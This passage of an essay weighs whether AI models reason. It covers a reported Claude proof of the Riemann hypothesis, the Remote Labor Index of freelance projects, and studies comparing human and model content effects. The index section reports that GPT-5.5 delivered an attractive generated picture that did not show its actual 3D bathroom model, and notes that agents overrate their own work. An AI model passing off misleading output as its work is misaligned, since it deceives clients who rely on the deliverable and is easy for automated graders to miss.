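It is harder to say how much of the Riemann proof was due to Alpöge. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton and that, after college, he told an interviewer he dreamed of solving this problem. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, compared Alpöge and Claude to a very skilled jockey on a very fast horse. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* adds that the result does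 not show that the public version of Claude would find a proof if simply asked for one.

The October results are better evidence of what a model can do without expert guidance, because most came from the same procedure, without a mathematician guiding each one. However, people chose the problems, and OpenAI reported no progress on about nine in ten of them.

### A correct proof that explains little

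Most mathematicians had long believed the Riemann hypothesis and wanted to know why it was true. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that Tao said they had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from what Alpöge and Claude did, and that he compared it to strip-mining. Alpöge wrote that the code "is full of garbage" and called a machine-written version in ordinary language unreadable.

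This complaint is about what people gain from a proof. A derivation can be valid even if nobody understands it as a whole, so the complaint does not show that the steps were not reasoning. But it raises the question of whether Claude had an organizing idea or only found one acceptable step after another.

People began extracting explanations from the proof within two weeks. One team cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Mathematicians in Zagreb used their own AI tools to turn the proof into a readable article in a few days, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. MeteoWeb reports that on December 2, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, set out the core of the argument in six pages. The proof therefore contained a structure that people could follow, along with a great deal of unnecessary material. Only studies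 of Claude's internal activity could show whether the model represented that structure while it worked.

### Real freelance projects

A theorem's formal statement contains every requirement that a proof has to satisfy, whereas a client who orders an advertisement leaves many requirements unstated. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

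*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on a computer, do paid work. It collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms. The projects include work in architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

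The agent receives the original brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare the result with the professional's and choose one of these ratings:

1. It is worse than the professional's work, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the same standard and is better overall.

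The evaluators decide each project's rating by majority, and they agreed with one another about 94% of the time. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects rated 2 or 3, so an agent gets no credit for a nearly acceptable result.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic's announcement of November 9, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting.

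These scores depend on the setup as well as the model. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The center found this review especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

### Context, tools or skill?

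Mazeika and colleagues analyzed about 400 evaluations of the agents of 2025. They found these faults, and one piece of work could have several:

| Fault | Share of agents' work |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or empty files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between parts | 14.8% |

The table lists faults in the work without their causes, so it cannot show what share of the failures came from missing context. The examples suggest a mixture of causes. Corrupted files point mainly to trouble with tools. The agent that delivered an 8-second video had the information it needed, because the client had asked for 8 minutes. Drawings made of crude shapes suggest a lack of skill. If a house looks different in each picture, the agent either cannot keep the design consistent or does not check the pictures against one another.

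Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially in projects such as architecture and games, where checking requires looking at or using the result. The benefit from a second agent fits this explanation.

Other failures involve standards the brief doesn't state. One client wanted a new model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier AI models had, but its simple rounded prongs looked unprofessional, which a jeweler would know without being told. Mazeika and colleagues faced the same difficulty when evaluating work. They first tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked for an overall judgment instead.

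In another project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and provide realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not show the model. Smith would probably call this a failure of judgment, since a picture of a design is useful only if it shows the design.

The center found that agents' success rate did not fall on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

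The index leaves out much of what Suchman means by context. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking with a client or working in a team, and made sure the brief and files contained enough information. An agent with a perfect score might still fail to notice that a client had changed their mind. The unstated requirements that remain are mostly the standards of a trade, which a model can learn from examples.

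### Do models do best where a computer can check the answer?

Kambhampati attributes models' success in mathematics and programming to automatic checking, which allows plentiful rewards during training. A checker can also reject wrong attempts while the model works. Neither use of checking is easy when the product is a ring or an advertisement.

The Center for AI Safety found that these projects are hard to judge automatically. It built an automated judge for the index, adjusted it to match people's ratings of earlier models, and then tried it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. To catch the misleading bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the file and inspect the 3D model.

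In the Riemann proof project, the output that Lean checked was correct. But nothing checked for clarity, and the code was full of unnecessary steps and the version in ordinary language was unreadable. This fits Kambhampati's explanation well. Formal proofs have also become much faster to produce. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents wrote a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, while an earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days.

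The rise on the index is harder to explain this way, because no computer could reliably grade the work. Scores rose from 2.5% to 15.8% by mid-2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% in November. Even in 2025, most of the few successes were in creative work, such as sound effects and logos. But the rise doesn't refute the explanation. Better tools contributed to the rise, and a computer can check parts of a project, such as whether a file opens or a video has the right length. Developers can also train models on people's judgments. Even the center's flawed judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, and for training it may be enough to know which of two attempts is better.

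The explanation can account for contrary results in so many ways that it risks fitting any result. If people call a kind of work "checkable" only after models have become good at it, the explanation predicts nothing. A fair test would classify tasks as checkable or not in advance. Researchers would train a copy of a model with rewards for checkable answers only, then compare it with the original on new tasks of both kinds, giving both models the same tools. Experts would judge the work that a computer cannot grade, without knowing which model produced it. If the trained copy improved as much on those tasks as on the checkable ones, that would count strongly against the explanation.

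Such a test would also have to separate the effect of missing context from the effect of a missing automatic check. A theorem in Lean has both a complete statement and an automatic check, and a ring design has neither, so the test needs tasks that have only one. The requirements for proving a theorem in ordinary English are complete, but an expert has to judge the proof. If the task is to design a web page that makes more visitors buy something, software can count the sales, but nobody can say in advance what the visitors will like. If models did well on the proof and badly on the web page, missing context would explain the gap better than the lack of an automatic check.

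Rewarding models for correct proofs can reinforce a general method as well as memorized patterns, so models could be reasoning in the areas where they do best, even if Kambhampati is right about what those areas are.

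## Do people reason by matching patterns too?

Critics who say that language models only match patterns usually assume that people reason in some other way. A common reply is that human thought is pattern matching too. The weak version of this reply is that a mistake people also make cannot show that a model is unable to reason. Testing it requires only a comparison of their answers. The strong version is that people and models reach their answers in the same way, which requires evidence about what happens inside both.

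### When a believable conclusion seems to follow

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give a pair of arguments like these:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. So some students write essays.
- All students read. Some people who read are professors. So some students are professors.

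People often accept the first argument and are much less likely to accept the second, although both have the same invalid form. Suppose a town has three students, who read but never write essays, and two journalists, who do both. Then the premises of the first argument are true and its conclusion is false. Replacing the journalists with professors gives a counterexample to the second argument. People notice the flaw more easily in the second argument because they already disbelieve its conclusion.

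Psychologists call this a content effect. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and others, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues gave newly written arguments to people and to models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. The people and all the models did better when logic and belief agreed.

Another classic test shows four cards, marked D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could break it. Most people pick D, but they choose the 3 far more often than the 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The models also tended to do better with realistic rules. Lampinen and colleagues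 cite a study in which mathematics students and professional mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time.

The weak form of the reply is correct about errors like these, since nobody concludes from them that mathematicians can't reason. But such an error does show that the answer, whether a person's or a model's, did not depend on the right features of the problem. The reply also covers only mistakes that people make about as often as models do. On ConceptARC, for example, o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule with its right answers much more often than people did. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) also reports that earlier information disrupts a model's recall of later updates far more than a person's.

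### How belief gets into a model's logic

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause of the content effect inside ten models. These are the shares of arguments that one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, classified correctly when it answered immediately:

| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
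| Valid | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The size of the effect is the average advantage when belief and logic agree:

content effect = ½ × [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] ≈ 0.35

The effect of belief would be 0 for a model that ignored belief and 1 for a model that went by belief alone. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning first, the effect fell to about 0.10. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.21 to below 0.02.

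The researchers then calculated the average difference in a model's activity between arguments it labeled valid and arguments it labeled invalid. They did the same for single statements it labeled true or false. The directions of the two differences had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Adding the difference between true and false statements to the model's activity could make it label an invalid argument valid. The content effect was larger in models where the two directions were more similar.

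So these models partly confuse whether a conclusion follows from its premises with whether it is true, even though language models can also learn a general mechanism for logical arguments, as *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) notes.

Many psychologists explain the human effect with two kinds of thinking, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. The way models improve when they write out their reasoning looks similar, and Lampinen and colleagues found that people who took longer over the card problem did better. But nobody has added a "true" direction to a person's brain activity, so the resemblance is still only between the answers that people and models give.

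### Soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested the strong form of the reply in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. The study covered 25 models when they released it in June 2026 and 46 after they expanded it in October. They wrote 433 short problems about everyday causes and effects, each with two possible answers. Some problems involve choosing the outcome of an action, and others its cause. The 142 human participants answered 55 problems each.

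The table compares people with Gemma 4 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. Each row gives the average for a category of problems, with one example. The last column gives the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, so a negative number means the wrong answer scored higher.

| Example | People right | Gemma's score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ali pours water into an empty cup. Is the cup wet or dry? | 92% | 15.7 |
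| Ali fills the sink. Is the empty glass on the table wet or dry? | 79% | 2.7 |
| Ali faces away from Chicago, then turns 180 degrees. Is Chicago in front or behind? | 75% | 4.5 |
| A painting is to Ali's left, and Ali turns left. Is it in front or behind? | 67% | 1.3 |
| Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around. Is it now north or south? | 64% | −2.5 |
| A box is east of Ali, who turns around. Is it now east or west? | 58% | −7.3 |

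Overall, people got 71% right and Gemma got 61%, where guessing would give 50%. In a second group, people who saw a problem again tended to repeat their mistakes, and some wrote justifications for them, so carelessness doesn't explain all the errors.

The researchers compared averages for 22 groups of problems, one for each of 11 categories in each of the two formats. The correlation between people's accuracy and Gemma's score gap was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Within 15 of the groups, they found no significant difference between how well Gemma predicted an individual's answers and how well the average participant did.

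The correlation between people and Gemma was much lower, at 0.40, across sets of problems that differed by only one word. In one problem, there is coffee on the table and Ali turns on the stove. People correctly said 79% of the time that the coffee would get colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% said it would get colder. A straight line therefore accounts for about 79% of the variation (R²) among the broad groups, but only 16% when a single word changes. The same kinds of problem are hard for people and for Gemma, but there is much less overlap in which words cause difficulty.

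The stew result may not be a reasoning error. If people had been guessing, about half would have been right. They probably assumed that the writer would mention a stove only if it was heating the stew. They had less reason to assume this about coffee, which few people heat on a stove. If so, they were sensibly using context, drawing on what they know about stew to work out what the writer meant. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous.

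### Which parts of the model resemble people?

To find out why the answers were similar, Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, the parallel attention operations in each layer. They made two kinds of changes to each problem. One changed the right answer by altering a relation, such as "north of" to "south of". The other changed an irrelevant detail, such as replacing a painting with a mountain.

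The researchers then ran the original problem with one head's output replaced by its output from a changed version. In an invented example, the model's score gap starts at 5. It falls to 2 when the replacement comes from the version with "mountain", but only to 4.5 when it comes from the version with "south of". The irrelevant content changed the gap by 3 and the relation changed it by 0.5, so the researchers would class the head as content-sensitive. They would class a head with the opposite pattern as abstraction-sensitive.

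Gemma had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads. Switching off the most content-sensitive heads quickly made its answers less like people's. Switching off the most abstraction-sensitive ones affected the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. The results were similar on average across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models answer in human-like ways because they match patterns, and that people's everyday causal reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

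The evidence for the claim about models is fairly good, but switching off the content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more, so some of the lost resemblance may come from general damage. The result is also partly built into the definitions for problems that differ by one irrelevant word, because a head that responds identically to "coffee" and "stew" cannot help predict why people answer the two problems differently.

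The researchers inferred their claim about people from similar answers, because they could not switch off anything in the participants. They do not deny that people can represent abstract causes, and they note that someone who gets the compass problem wrong can reconsider and see the mistake.

The strongest models Studdiford and Lupyan tested also resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, avoiding many common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan think these models may match patterns at a more suitable level of abstraction. But if "pattern matching" covers both the mistakes and their absence, the term explains little about how a system works. Chang et al. (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, make it more useful by proposing a limit that experiments could contradict. They found that models have trouble forming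 a unified intermediate result when one variable affects the answer by several routes, and that a chain of thought does not remove this difficulty.

### Similar answers from different histories

Lampinen and colleagues consider two explanations for why both people and models show content effects. Models may imitate bad inferences in text that people wrote, or people and models may develop the same habit separately, because believable conclusions are usually true and relying on them usually works. To tell these explanations apart, they suggest changing what a model is trained on and checking whether the effect remains. If it disappeared when the training text contained no bad inferences, imitation would be the better explanation.

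People and language models also differ in how they learn. A language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read. People learn language by using it with others, who answer, misunderstand and correct them. Models that developers reward for correct answers get a kind of correction too, but it is much narrower than a child's. People also handle the things they talk about. Someone solving the card problem can imagine turning a card over because they have turned over cards. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the differences between people's answers and models'.

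Models can also do some things with patterns that most people can't. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the content words in texts with nonsense. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned a passage about "sprarb phlaint" and "strith phlaint" into a nearly correct account of how US federal law overrides state law. Given a sports report published the same day, it worked out that "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" meant 88 receptions for 884 yards, but it named the wrong teams and changed years of mediocrity to "steady growth".

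Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence rather than an alternative to it. Their examples support this, because recovering the law requires combining grammar with knowledge of the subject. But they admit that the full meaning of the legal passage seems beyond human readers, which counts against people and models working in exactly the same way.

### Is the brain a computer?

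The strong form of the reply is easiest to accept if the brain is a kind of computer. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) defends that view. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that people are complex systems whose behavior no computer model can capture. If they are right, no model can work as a person does in general, but one might still reason well about a narrower subject.

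van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation. They object to treating current AI systems as models of the mind, and call the systems "decoys". They offer a proof that nobody can build a human-like system by learning from examples in a realistic amount of time. In their setup, an engineer collects pairs of situations and human behavior and looks for a program A that satisfies

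P(A's behavior suits the situation) ≥ chance + ε

where ε is a small margin. If one of four possible behaviors suits each situation, chance is 25%, and the program only has to do slightly better. The proof shows that an efficient method for finding such programs would also solve a problem that theorists consider intractable, meaning that the work grows impossibly fast as the problem gets larger.

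*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. The proof requires the learning method to work for practically any source of examples, including ones nothing like human behavior. By the same reasoning, learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones would be intractable, though it is easy. Human behavior has a lot of structure that a learning method might exploit. The theorem therefore does not rule out human-like systems, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that anyone can build one.

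The warning about decoys does not depend on the proof. If psychologists assume that a model thinks like people because its answers look similar, they may stop looking for the differences.

### Criticisms that do not depend on mistakes

In *The brain is a computer is a brain*, Baria and Cross (2021) ask whom the comparison between brains and computers helps and whom it harms. They explicitly set aside whether the brain is a computer. When Stanford's medical center gave administrators access to COVID-19 vaccines ahead of front-line staff, the administrators blamed an "algorithm". Many people took this to mean machine learning, but it was a fairly simple formula designed by a few people. Protesters in the lobby cursed the algorithm rather than the people who had chosen the formula.

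This criticism, like Bender's of Albania's chatbot minister, does not depend on how well the system reasons, so evidence that people and models make similar mistakes does not affect it.

Nor does the comparison affect Suchman's point about situations. A person who saw only the photocopier's sensor readings might have been misled as well.

Error rates also cannot test some critics' claim that understanding requires a body, or caring about what happens. Two systems could reach the same answer about the stew by the same steps, even if only one of them had ever been hungry. But critics who infer from a model's mistakes alone that it cannot reason have to explain why the same inference would not apply to people.
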